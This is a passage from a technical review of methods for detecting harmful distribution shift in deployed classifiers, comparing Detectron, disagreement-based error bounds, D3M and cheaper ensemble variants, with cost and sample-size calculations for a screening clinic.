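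The argument requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. Even then, a harmful shift makes it possible for a copy to disagree with the deployed network on the new inputs, but a harmless shift can do so too. For example, the black border of the mammograms turns slightly grey on a new scanner. A copy can put large weights on the border pixels, which changes its predictions on the new scans but not on the old ones. If the deployed network does not use the border, its accuracy stays the same, yet Detectron can still flag the batch.

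Searching for disagreement can also work better than waiting for it. In Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images, every network relied on the digit, so an ordinary ensemble would have missed the failure when the digits became random. A copy could in principle learn to use the vehicle instead, which would still fit the training images but lead it to disagree on a zero above a truck. However, the same bias towards simple clues might stop the copies from learning to use the vehicle.

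Ginsberg and colleagues found some evidence that the copies disagree on inputs the deployed classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10.1, as Detectron set aside the photographs on which the copies disagreed, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining photographs rose, so those removed first were often misclassified.

They also proved that enough extra disagreement on new inputs implies a shift. But the theorem doesn't show that the shift is harmful, and it requires separate inputs for training the copies and for measuring their disagreement. Detectron uses the whole batch for both, because splitting 10 or 20 inputs would leave too few for each.

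The method can fail if the classifier is too flexible or too simple. A large network that trains for too long can memorise the batch and disagree on everything, even when the inputs are normal, so comparing the two disagreement rates no longer helps detect harmful shift. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when the rate on normal inputs is around 50%. If the classifier is too simple, there may be no alternative that fits the training data, so the copies can't disagree even when the deployed classifier is wrong.

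### Turning disagreement into a bound on error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use the same idea to limit how bad the error rate could be. They train one alternative classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on old inputs and disagree on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ = disagreement rate on new inputs − disagreement rate on old inputs

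If the critic were the perfect classifier, Δ would be exactly the rise in the deployed classifier's error. Since the true labels are not chosen to make the deployed classifier look bad, a critic trained for that purpose should reach a Δ at least as large. If it does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ old error + Δ + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

where n is the number of labelled old inputs, m is the number of new ones, and the rates are those measured on the samples.

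For example, suppose the old error is 5%, and the critic disagrees on 4% of 10,000 old scans and 19% of 1,000 new ones. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.046, so the new error is at most 5 + 15 + 4.6 = 24.6%. With only 50 new scans, that term alone adds 17.5 percentage points, so the bound is much less useful than Detectron for very small batches.

A critic free to be any function could disagree with the deployed classifier on all the new inputs, and the bound would exclude nothing. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics that use the deployed network's features or logits. The risk is that no allowed critic disagrees with the deployed classifier as much as the true labels do. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, assuming that some allowed critic disagrees enough is equivalent to assuming the bound itself. Kirsch and Gal had raised a similar objection to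 equating disagreement with error. The assumption is at least easy to interpret, and Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held in effectively every test across a wide range of image shifts, including some that lowered accuracy by 70%. Earlier methods often overestimated accuracy, especially when the true accuracy was low.

A clinic that withdraws its classifier when accuracy falls below 85% could be cautious and intervene whenever the bound no longer rules out an error rate above 15%. In the example, the clinic would intervene even though the true accuracy might still be 95%.

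### A correction to the training losses

Gradient-based training can't directly optimise whether a critic chooses a different class, because that is a yes-or-no outcome. Both methods minimise a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (December 2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, neither loss is Bayes consistent, meaning that minimising it can fail to maximise the discrepancy even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

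This happens because both losses average over all the classes the deployed classifier did not choose, although a critic disagrees whenever any one of those classes has the highest probability. Suppose there are five classes, and a certain kind of input counts half as much in the old data as in the new. The critic should disagree on it, because it gains more on the new data than it loses on the old. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives probability 1/3 to the deployed classifier's class and 1/6 to each of the other four, so the critic still agrees with the deployed classifier.

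Marchant and colleagues propose the loss

−ln(1 − p)

where p is the critic's probability for the deployed classifier's class. The best value of p in the example is still 1/3, but the critic can now put the remaining 2/3 on a single class, and so disagree.

They state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes. The example casts doubt on that claim, because splitting the 2/3 evenly gives the same loss, and the critic then agrees. The new loss no longer forces the critic to spread its probability, but still allows it to.

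It did work better in practice, finding a discrepancy at least as large as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss did in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A larger discrepancy makes the error bound safer, since a weak critic produces a bound that is too low. But when Marchant and colleagues set the permitted failure rate δ low, the bound failed more often than δ allowed with either loss. This weakens the earlier report of near-perfect validity.

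They also put the new loss into Detectron and tested it on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. The AUROC for telling shifted batches from normal ones rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with batches of 10 patients, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 50 patients, the old loss already reached 0.995. The two losses are identical when there are only two classes, so the new one would not help a classifier that only decides between cancer and no cancer.

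### D3M replaces retraining with sampling

Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the training data on site. D3M, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues built on variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), needs neither once it is in use. It has three stages:

1. **Training.** Train a backbone with a VBLL, which gives each input a Gaussian distribution over its logits. The deployed classifier chooses the class with the highest average probability under this distribution.
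2. **Calibration.** Draw a batch of normal inputs from held-out data. For each input, draw 5,000 sets of logits, convert each into probabilities, and draw a class at random from those probabilities. The first draw for every input forms one set of answers, the second draw another, and so on. Compute how often each set disagrees with the deployed classifier, and keep only the highest of the 5,000 rates. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
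3. **Deployment.** Compute the highest disagreement rate for a new batch in the same way. Sound the alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the calibration values, or the top 5% for a stricter alarm.

The highest rate is meant to replace Detectron's search, since one of thousands of plausible last layers might disagree strongly with the deployed classifier. But the sampled layers agree too often for this to work by itself, so D3M draws classes at random. It also divides the logits by a temperature τ before computing probabilities.

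### D3M's score mostly reflects low confidence

Nguyen and colleagues do not work out what these random draws do to the score, but it follows from the procedure they describe. The average of the sampled probabilities is the deployed classifier's own prediction. With τ = 1, a randomly drawn class therefore differs from the deployed classifier's choice with probability

1 − confidence

whether or not the sampled last layers disagree. The chance is 30% if half the samples give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.5, 0.5), just as it is if they all give (0.7, 0.3).

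D3M also draws logits separately for each input, so a set of answers doesn't come from one consistent classifier. The number of disagreements in each set and the highest number among 5,000 sets depend only on the confidences in the batch. At τ = 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for the heart-disease records and CIFAR-10.1, D3M is thus a noisy way to monitor confidence. Uncertainty about the weights affects the score only by changing the average prediction.

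In the example of the harmless scanner change, for a batch of 50 old scans, each with a confidence of 0.95, a typical set of answers contains two or three disagreements, and the largest count among the 5,000 sets is usually nine to 11. If the new scanner lowers every confidence to 0.85, the largest count is usually 17 to 19. D3M would then sound the alarm practically every time, although accuracy is still 95%. In the earlier invented failure, where accuracy fell from 88% to 74% while every confidence stayed the same, D3M would sound the alarm only at its usual false-alarm rate.

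For the Camelyon17 tissue slides, Nguyen and colleagues used τ = 2. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81, so even identical samples would disagree with the deployed classifier 19% of the time instead of 5%. The score depends on these softened confidences, which still mix uncertainty within each sample with differences between samples.

D3M can still be useful, because confidence often falls when accuracy falls. But its results are not evidence that disagreement provides any information beyond confidence. To test that, researchers would have to compare D3M with the average confidence of the same network, which Nguyen and colleagues did not include among the older methods in their comparison.

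### How often the tests detect harm

The main comparison covers three shifts that lower accuracy. In the first, the heart-disease classifier learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and was tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second shift is CIFAR-10.1, and the third is Camelyon17 slides from a different hospital. The table gives the percentage of batches that set off each alarm, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

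| Test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13, 22, 46 | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 |
| Domain classifier | 15, 51, 98 | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 2, 0, 32 | 23, 40, 74 | 10, 11, 13 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 13, 32, 64 | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24, 57, 82 | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45, 88, 100 | 35, 56, 92 | 97, 100, 100 |
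| D3M, average of ten runs | 38, 25, 69 | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |
| D3M, standard deviation across runs | 19, 28, 33 | 10, 10, 12 | 20, 5, 2 |

Black-box shift detection applies a KS test to each class probability from a single network and corrects for running several tests. The domain classifier method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and signals a shift if the classifier does better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen.

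Nguyen and colleagues give 10% as the false-alarm rate for their whole comparison, but their figures for the older methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a rate of 5%. The older tests would probably detect more at 10%. The relative Mahalanobis alarm's 4% on CIFAR-10.1 is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce with no shift.

The comparison favored D3M in other ways too. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how often it detected the harmful shifts, which a clinic can't do before the shift happens, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data. Even so, Detectron with entropy did better than D3M at 50 inputs on heart disease and CIFAR-10.1, and about equally well on the slides.

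With 50 heart patients, D3M's detection rate averaged 69% across runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so some trained monitors caught nearly every harmful batch and others missed many. This spread is a practical problem because a clinic would have only one of these monitors. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of batches on all three tasks, and the spread almost disappeared.

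For ordinary ensembles, disagreement was a less reliable signal than entropy. The disagreement test counts the inputs on which the members do not all agree. With 50 slides, it detected 13% of harmful batches, while entropy detected 82%. With 50 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, disagreement did slightly better than entropy, but the difference was within the margin of error. Entropy's greater reliability fits the earlier evidence that much of an ensemble's usefulness comes from its members' own uncertainty.

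The table can't show whether an ensemble's extra networks help, because it doesn't include the entropy of a single network. Black-box shift detection uses one network, and it did about as well as ensemble entropy with 50 slides but much worse on CIFAR-10.1. The gap on CIFAR-10.1 could come from the different scores the two methods use rather than from the number of networks.

Detectron's lead was clearest on the slides, where it caught 97% of harmful batches with ten inputs. On heart disease, part of its lead could come from the underlying classifiers, since Ginsberg and colleagues used decision trees for Detectron and small neural networks for the ensemble. The other tests improved with more data. The domain classifier caught up with Detectron at 40 patients, and ensemble entropy caught up at 100. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) likewise favours Detectron mainly for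 batches of fewer than 100 inputs.

### Harmless changes and the limits of the guarantees

These detection rates don't measure how the methods respond to harmless shifts, which are the harder test for an alarm meant to detect harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on a gradual change in hospital records from 2018 to 2021 that barely affected their mortality model's performance. With batches of 200 patients and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the other methods.

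This evidence from real hospital data is useful, but it covers only one gradual change. If the model's confidence also stayed steady over those years, an alarm based on confidence would not have gone off either. The harmful shift in the same data was much cruder. The model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and the researchers added patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Every method detected that change once it was large.

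Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised D3M that handles only two classes. This version searches all classifiers that are accurate on the old data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed classifier. The real D3M samples classifiers instead, and some of them may be inaccurate on the old data. The proofs also assume that inputs are drawn independently and that the relation between input and label stays the same.

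Under these assumptions, the idealised test keeps false alarms close to the permitted rate when no accurate classifier disagrees more on the new data than on the old. But a harmless shift can also allow more disagreement, as the grey border does. To connect disagreement with harm, Nguyen and colleagues require disagreement to increase by at least 2(κ + ε). ε is a small error rate on the old data, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions give to any event. Disagreement between two classifiers is itself such an event, so it can't increase by more than κ. The condition can therefore never hold for a real shift, so the proof doesn't establish that more disagreement means lower accuracy.

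The idealised test can also miss harm, because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of old inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, but if each is wrong on 20%, they can disagree on up to 40%. If a mediocre deployed classifier already allows that much disagreement on normal data, the highest rate may not rise when the data shift and the classifier's accuracy falls. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate then stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the clinic collects. They propose deploying a more accurate classifier from the start.

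## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of four networks takes four times the training, storage and computation of one. Several designs reduce these requirements by letting members share weights, computation or a training run. Sharing also tends to make members more alike, so a substitute can predict nearly as well as a full ensemble but give a monitor very little disagreement to measure.

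### BatchEnsemble

In the design that Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) introduced in *BatchEnsemble*, all members share one weight matrix W in each layer, and each member rescales it. Member i has its own list rᵢ, with one number per input of the layer, and its own list sᵢ, with one number per output. Its weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The weight from input a to output b is therefore W's entry times the a-th number in rᵢ and the b-th number in sᵢ. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one another.

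For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 4 × 512 × 512 = 1,048,576 weights. A four-member BatchEnsemble needs 512 × 512 + 4 × (512 + 512) = 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single network.

The saving in time is less certain. A processor can run all four members in one batch, but it still has to multiply by W four times. Wen and colleagues reported that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks. But *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports 2.55 milliseconds per photograph for BatchEnsemble, 2.54 for four separate networks and 0.63 for one. Batching helps only if a single network leaves part of the processor idle. Training BatchEnsemble can also take nearly as long as training a full ensemble. When Zamyatin and colleagues showed every photograph to every member, BatchEnsemble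 trained in 61 minutes, a deep ensemble in 75 and a single network in 15.

### The MNIST diagnosis

Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had almost no mutual information in CIFAR-10 tests. To find out why, they trained a small fully connected network with four members on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared the members' predictions on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing.

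The disagreement rate was close to zero on all three sets. The members' weights were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 1, the value for vectors that point in the same direction. By contrast, the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights.

Zamyatin and colleagues link this to the shared matrix. Dividing one member's weights by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-one matrix, a constraint that excludes almost every combination of weights that separate networks could reach. The constraint alone doesn't prove the members must predict alike, because the remaining combinations can include very different classifiers. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the rescaling is small relative to the shared weights, and that the training signal common to all members overwhelms it.

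Results from a fully connected network also ruled out another explanation. In convolutional layers, BatchEnsemble usually only strengthens or weakens whole channels. When Zamyatin and colleagues instead rescaled the weights inside each filter of their CIFAR-10 network, mutual information on corrupted photographs rose to 0.039, still less than a quarter of the deep ensemble's, and accuracy fell from 54.7% to 52.1%. The change also removes most of the saving in parameters, because each member needs six numbers of its own for each 3 × 3 filter. Four members need 33 numbers per filter, compared with 36 for four separate networks.

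### A more favourable result on tabular data

Another evaluation from January 2026, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues), found the opposite, with BatchEnsemble matching deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data. The experiments used ten members and small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units.

To create a shift in the tabular data, they removed from training every row with a value in the top or bottom 2.5% of either of the two most influential numerical columns. These rows went into the test set and should make up about half of it. The table shows disagreement on the ordinary and shifted test sets, measured as mutual information for the first three tasks and as the variance of the members' means for the last two.

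| Task | Rows of data | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.004 → 0.007 |
| Vowel type | 5,404 | 0.009 → 0.026 | 0.007 → 0.017 | 0.022 → 0.034 |
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.027 → 0.031 | 0.022 → 0.022 |
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.000 → 0.001 | 0.027 → 0.029 |
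| California house prices | 20,640 | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.001 → 0.386 | 0.013 → 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's members clearly disagreed here, and on vowels and house prices they disagreed more after the shift. On house prices, the deep ensemble's variance rose to five times BatchEnsemble's, but both had a mean squared error of only about 0.03, so the deep ensemble's larger rise was a worse guide to the size of the error.

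### Why the two evaluations differ

The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Blørstad and colleagues base their favourable conclusion mainly on the averaged predictions, which they assess by log probability, Brier score and calibration. On some of their tasks, the methods score almost the same. On ordinary vowel data, even a single network tied with the ensembles on all of these measures.

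But the members were more diverse than on MNIST, and Blørstad and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for that. They suggest that convolutional networks make it hard for members to differ because these networks reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this can't explain the MNIST result, which came from a fully connected network.

The starting values are a plausible cause. Blørstad and colleagues filled rᵢ and sᵢ with random signs, +1 or −1, as Wen and colleagues recommend. Two members then start with opposite signs on about half their weights, so their cosine similarity is near zero. Many of the numbers in rᵢ and sᵢ would have to change sign before the members could become identical. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives an expected similarity of 0.64 before training. Neither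 group compared the two sets of starting values on the same task.

The members on tabular data also had more weights of their own relative to the weights they shared. Each member's own weights equaled 7% to 16% of the shared total in the three tabular classification tasks, compared with about 2% in the MNIST network and 0.1% in the CIFAR-10 network.

The amount of training data may also matter. Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than separate networks when trained on all of CIFAR-10, but about as much when trained on half of it or less. They reason that with little data, weights stay close to their different starting values. The classification results above fit this pattern. On ordinary data, BatchEnsemble's mutual information was more than twice the deep ensemble's for the dataset with 569 rows, but a quarter of it for the dataset with 48,842. Three datasets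 are too few to separate this explanation from the others.

A clinic with a large image classifier is closer to the case where BatchEnsemble did badly. Before building an alarm on the ensemble members, it could measure how often they disagree on ordinary scans, which requires no labels. If they almost never disagree, random signs are an easy change to try.

### Several small networks inside one

Havasi and colleagues' multi-input multi-output network (MIMO) makes all its predictions in a single pass. It takes M images at once and has M outputs. During training, the images are different, and each output learns to classify its corresponding image. Features of the other images don't help it do so, so the network divides into subnetworks that hardly interact. In use, the network receives M copies of the same scan, and its M outputs serve as the ensemble members' predictions.

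The subnetworks nominally share every layer except the first and last, but nearly every hidden unit responded to only one of the input images. The additional weights made up 0.03% of the network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the subnetworks' predictions differed from one another as much as those of separately trained networks, whereas three outputs on a network that received a single image made nearly identical predictions.

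Havasi and colleagues didn't measure whether MIMO's disagreement rises under shift, but they did test its averaged predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Milliseconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.153 | 0.63 |
| One input, three outputs | 76.6% | 0.144 | 0.64 |
| MIMO, three subnetworks | 76.6% | 0.112 | 0.64 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 77.5% | 0.129 | 2.55 |
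| Four thin networks | 77.2% | 0.089 | 0.82 |
| Four full networks | 77.9% | 0.087 | 2.54 |

MIMO needs a network with spare capacity. A standard 50-layer network for ImageNet couldn't fit two independent subnetworks, so Havasi and colleagues gave both the same training image 60% of the time, which let them share features. Always using the same image would make the subnetworks highly correlated and remove the benefit of combining them. With the 60% setting, accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 40.5% to 43.3%, but calibration didn't improve.

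The thin networks in the table have half the usual number of filters. They were almost as well calibrated as four full networks, in a third of the time. Because they train separately and share nothing, they avoid the problem that BatchEnsemble had on MNIST.

Packed-Ensembles put such small networks side by side in one larger network, so that a single pass runs them all. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, used grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into blocks that don't exchange information. For M members, a layer has

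α²/(Mγ)

times the weights of the original, where α widens the members and γ divides each of them into further blocks. With four members and α = γ = 2, this is half. The whole 18-layer network had 8.2 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for the original.

Laurent and colleagues report that Packed-Ensembles are as robust to distribution shift as deep ensembles. They also tested how well CIFAR-10 classifiers detect images of house numbers. With an 18-layer network, FPR@95 was 23.2% for the packed version, 18.0% for the deep ensemble and 33.8% for a single network. With 50 layers, the packed version did slightly better than the deep ensemble, at 14.4% against 15.5%. The detection score was the highest class probability, so these results don't measure disagreement among the members.

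### Masksembles and snapshot ensembles

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) argues that Monte Carlo dropout's predictions are too similar because every unit must learn to work with every other. Masksembles instead fix a small number of masks before training, and each mask defines one member of the ensemble. Members share the weights of any units their masks have in common.

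If each mask keeps one in every S units, two masks share on average a fraction 1/(2S − 1) of the units used by at least one of them. At S = 1 the members are identical, at S = 2 they share a third of those units, and at very large S they share almost none, like the members of a deep ensemble. On a small artificial problem, reducing the overlap made the members' predictions differ more from each other away from the training data.

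Masksembles need less training and storage than a full ensemble, but each mask still needs its own forward pass. In Laurent and colleagues' test of 18-layer networks on house numbers, Masksembles with four masks had an FPR@95 of 27.8%, between the results for the single network and the packed version. This again measures OOD detection with averaged predictions, not disagreement on shifted inputs.

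Snapshot ensembles reduce only the computation needed for training. The learning rate repeatedly falls, letting the network settle on a solution, then jumps back up to move it away. Engineers save a full copy of the weights each time the network settles. Each copy needs its own storage and its own forward pass, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the copies typically stay in the same region of good solutions.

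Fort and colleagues found that copies of a network saved during a single training run disagreed much less than separately trained networks. Baek and colleagues could still use the agreement between such copies to estimate accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within about two percentage points on average. Neither experiment tested repeated learning-rate cycles.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. Only the student has to run in production. The common version, which Wen and colleagues trace to work by Hinton and others in 2015, copies the members' average. For an average prediction q and a student's prediction u, a typical loss is

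−Σₖ qₖ ln uₖ

which is lowest when u equals q. Since the student sees only the average, it can keep the ensemble's predictive entropy but not its mutual information. For an entropy alarm that loss may not matter much, since disagreement added little to average uncertainty in Abe and colleagues' tests.

Ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed in 2020, keeps the spread as well. The student outputs the parameters β of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Training makes the members' actual predictions pₘ likely under that distribution, by minimising

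−(1/M) Σₘ ln Dir(pₘ; β)

With two classes, β values of (100, 100), (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) all give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5), but their mutual information is 0.002, 0.193 and 0.558 nats. One pass through the student is therefore enough to tell whether the members agree or contradict each other.

This signal is hard to preserve on shifted inputs. The members mostly agree on the original training scans, so the student gets few examples of the disagreement it's meant to reproduce. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that networks with Dirichlet outputs tend to be overconfident far from their training data unless they have additional training or a separate way to recognise such inputs. A clinic could include unlabelled scans from other machines in the distillation, because the ensemble supplies the targets. It would then need to compare the student's mutual information with the ensemble's on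 scans from a machine left out of the distillation.

The table compares each method with a single network. Disagreement is the mutual information measured on ordinary and heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. An empty cell means that the evidence above doesn't give a value, not that there was no disagreement.

| Method | Extra parameters | Forward passes | Measured disagreement under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
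| Deep ensemble, four members | 300% | 4 | 0.037 → 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 0.4% | 4, in one batch | 0.002 → 0.008 |
| MIMO, three subnetworks | 0.03% | 1 | |
| Masksembles, four masks | 0.6% | 4 | |
| Packed-Ensembles, four members | −27% | 1 | |
| Snapshot ensemble, four copies | 300% | 4 | |
| Distilled average | None | 1 | Always 0 |
| Distilled distribution | Almost none | 1 | |

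## What the warning costs in production

Some designs reduce training, storage or computation, but rarely all three. Which reduction matters depends on whether the extra networks help make every prediction or only monitor a single deployed network.

### What each method uses

Ovadia and colleagues give formulas for the computation and storage that most of the methods in their 2019 benchmark need. Let m be the computation or storage needed for the full network, d the amount needed for its last layer, and k the number of members. A deep ensemble needs mk of both. Monte Carlo dropout needs mk in computation but only m in storage, because a program can regenerate each random selection of units from a seed. Last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference need m + d(k − 1) in computation, which is barely more than m for most image classifiers.

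SWAG isn't in their list. According to Jordahn and colleagues, its storage and prediction time grow with the number of columns it keeps to describe how weights vary together. Drawing the members once and storing them avoids the extra prediction time. The table gives the formulas' results for typical settings, as multiples of the figures for one network.

| Method | Training | Stored weights | Computation per input | Processors for little added delay |
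|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| SWAG, 30 stored members | Slightly over 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus the curvature calculation | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 | 1 |

The training figure for dropout follows Gillis and Trappenberg. Ovadia and colleagues treat training and prediction as requiring equal compute, which would make dropout's training take ten times as much compute here. The lower figure fits the usual procedure, in which each training step uses one random selection of units per example.

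Published timings can also cover different things. In *Ribbon* (2026), the time for an ensemble includes training the additional members, while the time for dropout covers only prediction with an already trained network. Someone comparing the two could conclude that ensembles are slow at prediction, even though most of the time went into training.

An ensemble can predict faster than a Bayesian network after training. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) timed networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. With the larger training set, an ensemble of five networks took 1.3 hours to train, and two kinds of Bayesian network took 1.2 and 0.9 hours. Predicting the test set then took 0.03 seconds for the ensemble and 0.64 and 0.71 seconds for the Bayesian networks. The Bayesian networks drew 20 samples each, four times the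 number of ensemble members, but that explains only a fourfold difference. Some of the rest may come from batch sizes, which the researchers chose separately for each method.

*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) compares the speed of one ResNet-50 image classifier with that of two. Adding the second network cut throughput on a GPU from 826 to 439 images per second. On a CPU processing one image at a time, it raised the delay from 39.7 to 84.2 milliseconds.

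When a clinic retrains its classifier, the old ensemble members no longer match it, and some of their disagreement with the new version will reflect the update instead of a shift in the data. The clinic then has to train new members and set a new alarm threshold. With quarterly updates, a five-member ensemble needs 16 extra training runs a year, four per update. A last-layer Laplace approximation needs only a new curvature calculation and a new threshold after each update.

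### Serving every prediction or checking a sample

Using all five networks for every prediction takes five times as much computation as using one, but patients also get the ensemble's more accurate answers. An ensemble used only for monitoring doesn't improve predictions, but it can run overnight on separate machines, on a small share of the inputs, so nobody waits longer for a result.

If the deployed classifier is one of the five members and the operator checks 1% of inputs, the other four networks each process that 1%, which adds 4% to inference compute. Training still takes about five times as much compute as it would for one network. If the deployed classifier comes from a vendor and can't serve as a member, the check adds 5% to inference compute, and the operator has to train all five networks.

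At the same sampling rate, ten dropout passes add 10% and 30 SWAG members add 30%. The ensemble takes more computation to train, but a service with enough traffic would make up the difference. For example, if training on one image takes about three times as much computation as a prediction, training a network on 100,000 images for 100 epochs takes roughly as much as 30 million predictions. Four extra members therefore take as much as 120 million predictions. The ensemble saves 0.06 predictions per input compared with dropout, so it breaks even after two billion inputs. A service that classifies 100 million images a day would reach that number in 20 days.

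A screening service with 50,000 scans a year would make 200,000 predictions annually if it ran the four extra networks on every scan. These predictions would take less than 0.2% of the computation used to train those networks. Running the networks on only a sample of the scans would save almost nothing, and it would leave out scans that the alarm needs.

### How many inputs a test needs

The simplest alarm compares the average score of a batch with its usual level. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score on individual inputs, δ the rise that the operator wants to detect, and n the number of inputs in the batch. If the inputs are independent, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold lies 1.645 standard errors above the usual level. To detect the rise 90% of the time, the new average must lie another 1.282 standard errors above the threshold.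 Setting δ equal to the sum of these distances gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 8.57 × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a rise of one fifth of a standard deviation therefore takes about 214 inputs. Halving the rise quadruples the number, to 857. The formula assumes that the usual level is known almost exactly, from a large reference set. With only 1,000 reference inputs, the batch needs 272 inputs instead of 214. The formula also assumes that the spread of the score stays the same and that the batch average is roughly normal. Mutual information is often close to zero on most inputs and high on a few, so small batches may need a threshold set by simulation.

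The screening service sees about 1,000 scans a week. It collects 214 scans in a day or two if it monitors all of them, but needs about 21 weeks if it monitors only 1%.

Scans aren't independent, though. Those from one session share a machine, an operator and a local population. If sessions contain b scans each and the scores of two scans in the same session have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

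1 + (b − 1)ρ

With 20 scans per session and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and 214 scans become 621.

Correlation across a whole week sets a stricter limit. If every pair of scans from the same week has a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,000 scans carry only as much information as 91 independent ones, and no number of scans from that week can carry more than 100 would. At the stated rates, the service would need about three weeks to detect the rise. But a random sample of 100 scans a week would still carry as much information as 50 independent ones, so checking a tenth of the scans keeps more than half of the information.

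A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce between two and three false alarms a year, on average, when nothing has changed. Lowering the rate to 0.5% reduces this to about one every four years but raises the required number of independent inputs from 214 to 372.

### The deployed network's own score

The deployed network already processes every input, so its entropy or energy score is available without extra predictions. If inputs were independent, monitoring this score on all traffic could detect a rise one tenth as large, in standard deviations, as the smallest rise detectable by monitoring an ensemble score on a 1% sample. Correlation between inputs reduces that advantage, but the sampled ensemble still starts at a large disadvantage.

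By the same formula, when both monitors' predictions count toward computation, a test with M networks takes M × 8.57 × (σ/δ)² predictions. Five networks therefore use less computation than one only if the shift raises their score by more than √5, or 2.24, times as many standard deviations as it raises the single network's score. This is a demanding requirement for a busy web service with plenty of inputs.

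A clinic is more likely to run short of scans than of computing time. If one network's score rises by 0.20 standard deviations and the ensemble's by 0.25, detecting the rise takes 214 scans with the single network and 137 with the ensemble. The ensemble uses more than three times as much computation but could give a warning earlier.

Choosing a better score gives a similar gain with less computation. In Xia and Bouganis's 2022 tests, switching one network from entropy to energy helped more than adding four networks, except on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. A clinic can try both scores on stored predictions in an afternoon.

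### A larger network

The operator could also spend the money on a larger classifier. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy at different amounts of computation. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow networks together reached the same 95% accuracy as one much wider network, using 80 million operations per image instead of 150 million. On ImageNet, two copies of EfficientNet-B3 were more accurate than one B4, the next size up, and used fewer operations.

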